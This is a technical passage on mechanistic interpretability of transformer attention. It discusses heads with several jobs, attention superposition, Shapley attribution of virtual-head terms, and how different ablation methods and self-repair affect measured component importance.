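A list of head loadings is most useful if each head does one thing. Luger and colleagues found a head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does three. It was already known to attend from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. It also attends from the second piece of a long word to the first, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, though this last behaviour is strong only for years from 1000 to 1986. The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours.

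A neuron with several meanings is ambiguous because it always writes in the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell the meanings apart. A head can write in 64 or more directions, so it can keep its jobs separate on its own. A virtual head made from two such heads is harder to describe. If each head has three jobs, their product contains nine combinations. One of these might matter while the others are accidental, but the pair has only one composition score and one measured effect for all nine.

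### One job shared by several heads

The opposite case, in which several heads jointly perform one function, is called attention superposition. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for it by replacing each attention layer with a trained set of small units, each of which reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of a layer, with only 64 active per token. About a quarter of the units corresponded to several original heads. One unit, which predicts a repeated "you", drew almost equally on two induction heads in the same layer.

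In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report a similar experiment with an 18-layer model. They trained features that could move information using any weighted mixture of a layer's attention patterns, then trained others that had to use a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that features span heads in different layers. They ask readers to treat the results like informal remarks at a lab meeting.

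*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits the weights themselves into simpler parts. It reports that these parts usually extend over several heads of a layer, including the parts that attend to the previous token.

But in May 2026, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They ask for a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The "you" unit doesn't meet this standard, since both of its heads are recognizable induction heads. The unit may also partly result from the method, because copying a repeated token requires many directions, and a replacement whose units write only one direction each has to use separate units for separate words.

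The evidence that jobs are spread over several heads is therefore fairly good, but the stronger claim that individual heads can't be understood on their own is unproven. The weaker claim already affects the search for virtual heads. If two heads in one layer share a job equally, and two heads in a later layer share the job of reading the result, they form four virtual heads that each carry about a quarter of the effect. A method that ranks pairs of heads could place all four below a pair that works alone but matters less than the four combined.

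Term-importance analysis doesn't have this problem, because it adds together all the paths of a given order. The product H_2H_1 is the same however a researcher divides the two layers into parts, so the division matters only for naming the individual paths.

The units of He and colleagues would make those paths simpler but far more numerous. Leaving attention aside, if an earlier unit writes along w_O1 and a later unit reads along w_V2, the strength of their connection is the dot product w_V2 · w_O1. Two layers of Pythia-160M would have about 36 million pairs of units, compared with 144 pairs of heads. He and colleagues hoped that the finer units would reveal more cooperation between layers, but their early attempts to find units linked by Q- or K-composition failed.

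## Why a term's measured importance depends on the other terms

In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, each path adds the same amount to the logits regardless of the other paths. The loss isn't a sum of separate contributions from each path, because the softmax normalizes across all the logits. How much a path lowers the loss therefore depends on which other paths are already in the sum of logits.

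### Adding the same term early or late

In the toy model with OV weights of 0.5 and 2, adding the virtual head last raises the correct token's lead over the wrong one from 3.5 to 4.5 and lowers the loss by 0.019. Adding it right after the direct path raises the lead from 1 to 2 and lowers the loss by 0.186, about ten times as much.

A small increase in the correct token's logit lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. With only the direct path, p is 0.73 and the rate is 0.27. Adding the single heads raises p to 0.97 and reduces the rate to 0.03.

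But a term can also look more important when it comes later. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 0 and two wrong tokens each have a logit of 5. One term lowers the first wrong logit to 0, and another term does the same to the second. Whichever term comes first lowers the loss by 0.68 nats, because the other wrong token still has nearly all the probability, and the term that comes second lowers it by 3.91 nats.

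Term-importance analysis always adds the higher-order terms last. This order suits Elhage and colleagues' question of whether an account of the model that already includes the direct path and the single heads can leave out the virtual heads. It is less suitable for measuring how much useful information the virtual heads carry, because it credits the single heads with everything that both kinds of head supply.

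In a two-layer model, a researcher could reverse the order and add the virtual heads before the single heads, without running the model again. They would subtract the logits of the run with single heads from the full logits to get the virtual heads' contribution, then add it to the direct path's logits. But the model never learned to predict from that combination. If the virtual heads mainly correct what the single heads write, they could look harmful when the single heads are missing.

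### Averaging over every sequence

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a term's average effect over every sequence in which the terms could be added. If the direct path is always present and the two single heads count as one term, the toy model has only two sequences:

| Term | Loss reduction if added first | If added last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 0.284 | 0.116 | 0.200 |
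| Virtual head | 0.186 | 0.019 | 0.103 |
| Sum | 0.470 | 0.135 | 0.302 |

The two terms together lower the loss by 0.302. Adding up the first column counts their overlap twice, and adding up the second leaves it out, but the Shapley values give the right total. For n terms, the value of term i is

φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C with i) − v(C) ]

Here C runs over all sets of the other terms, |C| is the number of terms in the set, and v is the loss reduction with that set present. The first bracket is the fraction of sequences in which exactly the terms in C come before i.

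Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, apply the formula to a single head's queries, keys and values. They run the head with all eight combinations of original and altered inputs and measure how well its output lines up with the answer. In the naming circuit, mover heads get most of their credit from the queries, and inhibition heads get most of theirs from the keys. These shares are measured, whereas UNPACK gives each branch a third by convention.

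Shapley values still depend on what counts as one term. Treating the toy model's two single heads as separate terms lowers the virtual head's value from 0.103 to 0.094. Letting the direct path enter at any point, instead of always first, raises the virtual head's value to 0.172. The virtual head and the direct path then have equal values, because each adds 1 to the correct token's lead.

The amount of computation also depends on how the model is divided into terms. A 12-layer attention-only model has twelve orders besides the direct path, which makes 4,096 combinations. The ordinary runs already supply the logits of every order, so testing a combination only requires adding logits and computing a loss. Valuing individual paths takes far more computation. Even the two-layer model has 168 terms besides the direct path, so the formula for each one involves 2^167 sets of other terms, about 2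 × 10^50. *SHAPE* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which parts of a language model to delete, notes that exact computation is NP-hard, so practical methods usually estimate the average from random samples.

Averaging a term's effect over the possible orders can also hide the interaction that makes the effect depend on order. With two terms, the interaction is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, and each term's Shapley value is its effect when added first plus half of the interaction. In the toy model the interaction is 0.302 − 0.470 = −0.168, so the virtual head gets 0.186 − 0.084, or about 0.103. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) extends this formula to many attention heads by adding half of a head's interaction with each other head and ignoring interactions among larger groups.

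The virtual head's Shapley value of 0.103 is the average of its effects in the two sequences, and it doesn't lower the loss by that amount in either one. A term that lowered the loss by 0.103 in both sequences would get the same value, and so would one that lowered it by 0.306 in one sequence and raised it by 0.1 in the other. Researchers should therefore report the early and late effects alongside the average.

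In trained networks, a path's effect can vary widely with the state of other neurons. Liu and colleagues tested 100 strong paths in an image classifier while replacing random sets of other neurons with their baseline values, using 3,001 sets in all. The path contributions they calculated were close to each path's average effect, but the effects varied far more than that from one set to another.

### Strong paths that cancel

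A group of paths can have a small total because its members are weak or because strong members oppose each other. Liu and colleagues show this with the network that computes a + b − ab. If its inputs can only be 0 or 2, it outputs 2 when exactly one of them is 2 and 0 otherwise. With both inputs at 2, the output is 0, but none of the four paths is inactive:

| Path | Change when removed from the full network | Change when added to the empty network | Shapley value |
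|---|---|---|---|
| a directly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| b directly | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a through the product | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| b through the product | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | −4 | 4 | 0 |

Each number is the output with the path minus the output without it. Input a contributes 2 directly and −2 through the product, so a method that scores whole inputs would give it zero. Scoring the paths separately shows both contributions. Neither of the first two columns sums to the true output, because one includes the product twice and the other omits it.

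Liu and colleagues found the same thing in a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. One first-layer neuron is active on images of a 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for 3. It reaches that logit through 16,384 paths, whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The positive and negative totals are still about as large as those for the logits of 8 and 9, on which the neuron has a strong net effect.

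Cancellation was common across the first layer. Liu and colleagues compared the gross contribution, which is the sum of absolute values, with the net contribution. Dividing each neuron's contribution among its paths instead of its 128 connections to the next layer roughly tripled the ratio of gross to net, and the result was almost the same for networks trained from three random starting points. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because dividing a sum more finely can increase the gross total but never reduce it. A cancellation figure therefore needs to be reported with the size of the units used to calculate it.

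Virtual heads can naturally be measured one pair of heads at a time. In a two-layer model, a researcher could calculate how much each of the 144 pairs adds to the correct token's logit relative to the average logit, then total the positive and negative amounts separately. If both totals were large, the virtual heads would be active but opposed, and if both were small, they would be doing little. The researcher couldn't distinguish these cases using only the loss difference for the whole order.

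Removing terms one at a time can make terms look important even when removing them together has no effect. If one term adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing either shifts the logit by 5, but removing both leaves it unchanged. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits a model's weights into parts, requires that the parts it labels unimportant for a prediction be harmless to remove in any combination and to any degree. It therefore can't label both members of a cancelling pair unimportant just because removing them together is harmless.

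### Averaging over text

The loss is also an average over tokens, so a large effect on a few of them can barely change it. A term that lowers the loss by 3 nats on one token in 10,000 makes that token 20 times as likely, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.0003 nats. Another term could have the same average effect by lowering the loss by 0.0003 nats on every token. A random sample of 10,000 tokens would have a 37 percent chance of containing none of the tokens that the first term affects.

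The more a term's effect varies between tokens, the more text it takes to find the sign of its average effect. Suppose removing a term raises the loss by 0.30 on half of the tokens and lowers it by 0.28 on the rest. The average effect is 0.01, but the standard deviation is 0.29, so a 95 percent confidence interval would typically exclude zero only after about 3,200 independent tokens. With an average effect of 0.001 and the same standard deviation, it would take about 320,000.

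Single virtual weights are much harder to measure. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a billion tokens per estimate. It also plots the change in loss for separate batches of 16,384 tokens, and even weights that clearly help on average typically hurt in some batches. The whole model's loss is 4.94 nats below that of uniform guessing, or about 1.5 × 10^−8 nats per virtual weight if all 331 million share the improvement equally. At this scale, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the paper also compares each confidence interval with thresholds for a meaningful effect.

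The choice of text can change which connections appear important. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a test that removed each of GPT-2's 32,491 connections in turn and built circuits from the important ones. The circuit for naming the person mentioned only once scored 0.14 for faithfulness to the model on a sequence-completion task, and the circuit for sequence completion scored −0.15 on naming. A circuit built from equal amounts of both kinds of text scored 0.84 on naming and 0.46 on sequence completion. Averaging over mixed text can also make a virtual head's measured effect small if its task rarely comes up.

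Researchers who report a term's average effect should also report its total helpful and total harmful effects, each divided by the number of tokens. The difference between these two figures is the average effect, and their sum measures how much the term changes predictions in either direction. Reporting the share of this sum that comes from the most affected 1 percent of tokens would reveal rare but large effects. Confidence intervals should treat whole documents as the independent units, since nearby tokens tend to share a subject and repeat the same words. Researchers can calculate all of these figures without further runs if they save the loss on each token instead of only the mean.

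### Terms that do the same job

Two terms that do the same job can each look unimportant when removed alone. Suppose each adds 5 to the correct token's logit lead over a single alternative, and nothing else favours either token. Removing one term raises the loss by only 0.007, but removing both raises it by 0.693, about a hundred times as much. The terms' contributions to the logits still add, so the redundancy comes entirely from the softmax and the loss.

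*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) trains a toy model to learn the same copying task in two attention blocks, either of which is enough alone. To test for hidden redundancy, the paper removes a component from the full model and, separately, from a stripped-down circuit. If the removal does much more damage in the circuit, something outside the circuit was probably doing the same job. Comparing a term's early and late effects on the loss can reveal redundancy in a similar way. The toy virtual head's effect drops from 0.186 to 0.019, which shows that the single heads had already supplied most of its benefit.

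Redundancy also makes search results depend on the order of testing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tests the search algorithm ACDC on a small network with two heads that feed an OR gate, which is on if either input is on. ACDC removes the first input it tests because the gate stays on without it. It then keeps the second because the gate now depends on it. If ACDC tested the inputs in the opposite order, it would keep the other one.

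The reverse procedure starts from a run on altered text and restores original activations one at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this finds both inputs to an OR gate, since either can turn it on, but misses both inputs to an AND gate, which needs them together. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two procedures. Connections that matter only when removed belong to AND gates, those that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and those that matter both ways have additive effects. This method takes far fewer tests than trying every combination, but the classification works only if the two procedures use comparable cutoffs for importance.

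Redundancy in a language model can be more complicated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three mover heads from GPT-2 small's naming circuit changes the correct name's lead, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads, which do little in the intact model, largely replace them. Removing the mover and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. This redundancy doesn't come only from the softmax, because later heads change what they write when the mover heads are removed.

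Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup head can look identical to an irrelevant head in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. They therefore remove the main heads first, then measure how much more removing each remaining head affects the logits than it did in the intact model. This increase equals the sum of all that head's interactions with the removed heads, in pairs or larger groups, so they don't have to measure each interaction separately.

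A researcher can test every combination in a small group. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 neurons in three language models, trying all 4,096 subsets of each group. The test questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the neurons' activations from a question about only the first step often made the model favour "Simba" over "Scar".

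The full group of neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer alone, so there is more than one correct answer to which neurons are responsible. On average, a subset's effect was roughly 20 percent smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects, although few individual pairs interacted strongly. Redundancy was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

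### The case for measuring whole orders

Elhage and colleagues had good reason to remove all the virtual heads together, because testing them one at a time can miss nearly all of their combined effect. Suppose the direct path gives the correct token a lead of 1, each of 144 virtual heads adds 0.05, and there are no other terms. Removing one virtual head from the full model raises the loss by about 0.000014, and the 144 separate increases add up to only 0.002. Removing all the virtual heads together raises the loss by 0.313.

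*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also removes heads in groups, to study how information from an image reaches a model's written answer. Removing single heads suggested that many heads share the work. The study therefore estimates each head's contribution by removing 75 percent of the heads at a time, which leaves fewer heads to compensate for the missing ones. Removing more than half of the heads at a time gave better rankings than removing fewer, in that fewer top-ranked heads were needed to reproduce the model's behaviour equally well.

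Measuring all terms of one order together detects redundancy among paths of equal length, but not redundancy between virtual heads and single heads. If both supply the same prediction, removing all the virtual heads changes little. In a two-layer model, adding the virtual heads after the direct path but before the single heads would reveal the overlap, and the existing runs already provide the logits for that test.

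## What replaces a removed term and how the model compensates

A later layer always receives a full vector, so removing a head's output means replacing it with something else. Term-importance analysis uses zeros, which are the natural choice in the path expansion because they delete terms from the sum. But zeroing an output may give later layers inputs that never occurred in training. Other replacements can give very different losses, and later components may change their outputs when an earlier one is removed.

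### Four ways to fill the gap

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another random text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced optimal ablation, which uses the constant vector that minimizes the ablated model's average loss. No formula gives this constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

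A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a component writes 5 on texts where the right answer is "yes", which make up three quarters of all texts, and 3 on texts where it is "no". Later computation subtracts 4 to give the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". In the intact model, the right answer's logit is therefore 1 higher than the wrong answer's on every text, which gives a loss of 0.313.

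| Replacement | Value passed on | Rise in loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.70 | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Resample | 5 or 3, at random | 0.375 | What happens if its output comes from an unrelated text? |
| Mean | 4.5 | 0.286 | How much does its variation between texts help? |
| Optimal | 5.10 | 0.249 | How well can the rest of the model do without its information? |

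All four methods remove the same information, but replacing the term with zero raises the loss eleven times as much as replacing it with the optimal constant. The later computation normally receives values near 4, so a zero has the same effect as very strong evidence for "no".

Li and Janson call this second kind of damage spoofing, and they call the loss of the information itself deletion. A replacement can make the model treat a text as a different one, or it can conflict with what other components have written and produce activations that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues describe a similar problem in models with MLPs, where removing a head may shift the input of some neurons enough to break them, even if the head had no meaningful role.

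Optimal ablation can't have a higher loss than zero, mean or resample ablation. Zero and mean ablation each use one constant, and the optimal constant is by definition the one with the lowest loss. Resampling chooses its vectors without regard to the current text, so its loss is an average over the losses of different constants, none of which is lower than the optimal constant's. Since the optimal constant also carries no information about the current text, Li and Janson attribute all the excess loss of the other methods to spoofing.

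In one comparison of the methods, each head and MLP in GPT-2 small was ablated separately on the task of naming the person whose name isn't repeated. Loss was measured against the intact model's predictions. For the median component, the rise in loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the rise under zero ablation, 17.7 percent of the rise under resampling and 33.0 percent of the rise under mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage found with the usual methods comes from the values they substitute.

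The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared other ablation methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching sentence with other names, much as path patching does. Optimal ablation ranked the components most similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.907. Resampling and mean ablation reached about 0.83, and zero ablation reached 0.590. Counterfactual ablation measures something narrower than the other methods do, because it keeps whatever the two sentences have in common.

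The replacement method also affects judgments about whole circuits. Researchers originally chose the naming circuit's connections by hand. When Li and Janson replaced everything outside the circuit by mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, an automatic search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 percent lower than that of the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-built one had a loss only 29 percent lower.

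Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. The constant may be a vector that the component never writes, like the 5.10 in the example. On a narrow task, the constant can also supply information common to all the texts, so a component that provides that information may look unimportant.

### Zeros in term-importance analysis

When term-importance analysis replaces every head's contribution to the residual stream with zero, the layer-2 heads read only the embedding. In training they always read the embedding plus the outputs of twelve layer-1 heads. In a model without MLPs or normalization, a head with a frozen attention pattern is a fixed linear map, so this unfamiliar input can't make it behave erratically. The distortion arises at the logits, which lose any constant amounts that the removed terms supplied.

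Suppose the virtual heads together raise the logit of "the" by about the same amount on every text. Zeroing them removes this constant correction along with their text-dependent effects. In a two-layer model, a researcher could separate the two without further runs by averaging the virtual heads' contribution to the logits over many tokens and adding that average to the logits of the run with single heads. This restores the constant part, so the remaining gap in loss measures what the virtual heads add beyond it.

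Replacing removed terms with the best constant instead of zeros could only strengthen the original finding that virtual heads had a small effect in the 2021 model. Optimal ablation can choose zero as its constant, so it would give the virtual heads an effect no larger than the one Elhage and colleagues measured. The single heads had a much larger effect, part of which could come from losing a constant.

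### What frozen attention patterns leave in place

Freezing the attention patterns puts the model in a state that no text could produce, because a head normally computes its keys and values from the same residual stream. The first run computes the patterns from the complete stream, and later runs reuse them after removing some of the outputs that shaped them. In the run with single heads only, an induction head still attends to the right token because a previous-token head contributed to its keys in the first run, but its values contain nothing from that head.

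Li and Janson use "total ablation" only for replacements that carry no information about the current text. Frozen attention patterns do carry such information, so term-importance analysis is only a partial ablation. For virtual heads, this matters only in models with more than two layers, where virtual heads can affect attention in later layers, as they do in GPT-2 small's naming circuit.

The same choice arises when a researcher removes one ordinary head. Olsson and colleagues distinguish two procedures:

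- **Full ablation** replaces the head's output with zeros and lets the rest of the model recompute everything, including later attention patterns.
- **Pattern-preserving ablation** zeroes the head while all attention patterns stay frozen.

In an attention-only model, leaving normalization aside, pattern-preserving ablation is the same as subtracting every term that contains the head. For a layer-1 head in the two-layer model, that means 13 of the 169 terms: its own term and the twelve virtual heads it belongs to. The methods compare as follows:

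| Contribution of a layer-1 head | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation | Removing all virtual heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the logits | removed | removed | kept |
| Through later values | removed | removed | removed |
| Through later queries and keys | removed | kept | kept |

The two kinds of head ablation should differ most for previous-token heads. Full ablation removes the keys that induction heads rely on, while pattern-preserving ablation lets them keep attending to the right tokens. For heads in the last layer, the procedures are identical because no later head reads their output. The induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models are in the last layer, so their finding that these heads provide almost all of the in-context learning doesn't depend on the choice of procedure.

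*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from both procedures. That is plausible for heads that act mainly through values or directly on the logits, but it can't hold for every head that shapes later attention patterns.

Researchers can also test a hypothesis about an attention head by replacing the head's attention pattern with the one the hypothesis predicts. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes this test in two-layer attention-only models. Making a previous-token head attend exactly one token back recovered 99 percent of the loss caused by ablating the head. Making an induction head attend only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 percent, and also allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent. The unrecovered quarter shows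 that the induction head's real pattern contains more than the textbook account of induction describes.

### How later components make up for a removed one

If later components are free to respond, they often make up for part of what a removed component contributed. Researchers call this self-repair. They measure it by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit when everything else stays fixed:

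self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top answer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect on it, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers and so should do at least as much damage as losing the direct effect alone.

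Sometimes a later attention layer compensated for the ablated one. After the ablation of attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. With depth, more of the compensation came from MLPs and less from later attention layers.

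"Interpretability in the Wild", which first described backup heads in GPT-2 small, suggested that they might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They resampled each head's output in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, ran similar tests on other models, and focused on the 2 percent of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Previous-token and induction heads didn't seem to undergo self-repair, although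 Rushing and Nanda call that observation anecdotal.

Part of the repair comes from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a scale S. If the scale is S' after ablation, and no later component responds, then

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the new normalization scale S' is smaller than the original scale S and all the remaining contributions grow. For example, if the correct logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02, then rescaling the original logit adds 15 × 0.02 = 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

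The choice of replacement also affects how often ablating a head reduces the normalization scale. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation reduced the scale on every token, mean ablation on 98.75 percent and resampling on 90.66 percent. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat this figure as a rough indication.

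A few MLP neurons also account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the most active repairing neuron compensated for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. Such neurons often counteract the head's effect in the intact model and do so less after ablation. The neurons involved vary from text to text.

Attention heads respond to a removal by changing where they attend. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 small after the three mover heads that copy the right name are removed. Two later heads normally attend to the name that the mover heads have predicted and lower its logit. Without the mover heads, they attend to it less and suppress it less, which explains 39 percent of the self-repair. Backup heads instead attend to the name more.

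### Opposition that was already there

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that ablation mostly releases opposition already active in the intact model, whereas the word "repair" suggests that components switch on when something breaks. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually moved these neurons from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

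They call the position on this line the dose, λ. It is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. The contribution of a later unit r to the verdict closely followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Most later units responded roughly linearly to the dose, whereas a component that switched on only after a large enough change would stay flat at first and then jump. Of the 81 later units that the change could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the original signal. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small's naming circuit, seven of the ten heads that the change could reach showed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

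This is good evidence against sudden activation, at least for these units. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their weights point to words for truth or falsehood, and used only one kind of judgment in the four larger models. The line also holds only between doses of 1 and −1, and zero ablation can produce a dose far outside that range. If a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −5, which is much further toward "false" than the false statement itself puts it.

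Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked to normalization, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the interventions aren't equivalent, because removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while moving a neuron to its value on a similar statement may not. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block from a vision model with making random changes of equal size, and finds that compensation depends on what the block computed, not only on the size of the change.

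In an attention-only model with frozen patterns and no normalization, the straight-line rule is exact. Scaling a layer-1 head's output scales all its virtual heads by the same factor, and some of them may oppose its direct contribution. Suppose the head adds 1 to a logit directly and one of its virtual heads subtracts 0.7. Removing the layer-1 head then lowers the logit by only 0.3, so the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, although no component has changed how it works. Term-importance analysis measures the two contributions separately, the 1 as a first-order term and the −0.7 as a second-order term.

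### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into parts that add up. They remove heads that retrieve the right name and measure how far the correct name's lead over the repeated name falls:

H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the lead, and D is the direct contribution lost. R is the effect of weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, B is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of the final normalization. Zeroing ten retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from weaker suppression and 0.51 from other heads and MLPs. Most of the rest came from normalization.

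The amount of repair fell sharply with size. When removal cost 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model repaired all of it and slightly more. The 12-billion-parameter model repaired only about 0.12. To see which heads mattered, Gupta and colleagues held the later heads' outputs at their normal values, so they couldn't respond:

| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
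|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.797 | 0.851 |
| Fall in lead, all heads free to respond | −0.067 | 0.581 |
| Fall with backup heads held | 0.078 | 0.878 |
| Fall with backup and suppression heads held | 0.728 | 1.018 |

In the small model, most of the repair comes from suppression heads, which had more suppression to release. In the large model, the backup heads still prevent about 0.3 logits of damage, but other changes offset much of their help. In the last row, the large model loses more than the removed heads contributed directly, so some of its later computation makes the damage worse.

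These results cover one naming task, so they don't give a general rate of repair. McGrath and colleagues found about 70 percent repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, while Gupta and colleagues found about a third in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. But McGrath and colleagues resampled whole layers on factual prompts, whereas Gupta and colleagues zeroed selected heads.

### Which repairs freezing blocks

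Freezing the attention patterns stops suppression heads from looking away and backup heads from attending more to the right name. It leaves the other routes open:

| Source of repair | With frozen attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Later heads attend to different positions | blocked |
| Later heads' values no longer contain a signal they had been cancelling | remains |
| Normalization enlarges the remaining contributions | remains unless its scaling factors are frozen too |
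| MLP neurons change their outputs | remains unless their outputs or activation ratios are frozen too |

The 2021 models used layer normalization, and the published algorithm freezes only the attention patterns, so the normalization scales can change when terms are removed. If removing the virtual heads reduced the norm of the residual stream, normalization would scale up the remaining terms and could hide part of the virtual heads' effect.

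Freezing gives a cleaner measurement of how much the removed terms matter while the rest of the model behaves as before, but it doesn't show what would happen if later heads could respond to the removal.

### Three questions behind one loss difference

Researchers often say that a term "matters" without specifying which of these they mean:

| Question | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| What does the term contribute in the intact model? | Its contribution to the logits on a normal run |
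| What does the model lose without it? | The loss after removal, with everything else free to respond |
| What would a model trained without it lose? | The final loss of a second model that never had the term |

Altering a set of heads can change their direct contribution much more than it changes the model's output. Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. Measuring only the output would therefore underestimate the drop in the heads' direct contribution by about two thirds.

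Removal can even appear to improve an ability. Olsson and colleagues score in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. For most heads other than induction heads, ablation improved this score. Their explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from ordinary word statistics or from earlier text, so damaging the model's use of word statistics leaves more for in-context learning to contribute.

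Term-importance analysis keeps the original attention patterns, so it comes closest to measuring what a term contributes in the intact model. It measures that contribution by the effect on the loss, so the result still depends on which other terms are present. It gives little evidence of how the model would compensate if later heads could respond to the removal, and none of what training would have produced without the term.

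Answering that last question requires intervening during training. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, ablating an induction head in a trained model shows only that the behaviour depends on the head at that stage, not that the ability arose because the head formed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) therefore holds chosen activations fixed throughout training to see how the parts of an induction circuit develop.

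Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head can mix a position's key with the previous position's key, much as in Xu and colleagues' modified attention. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. A model trained this way can therefore work without a previous-token head, even though an ordinary two-layer model may depend completely on its own once trained.

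The same can be true of a virtual head. Adhikari's two-layer naming model fails almost completely when its virtual head is removed, yet a one-layer model with two heads solves the task perfectly. A two-layer model whose second head reads only the embedding is equivalent to that one-layer model. A two-layer model trained without V-composition could therefore, in principle, do just as well on this task.

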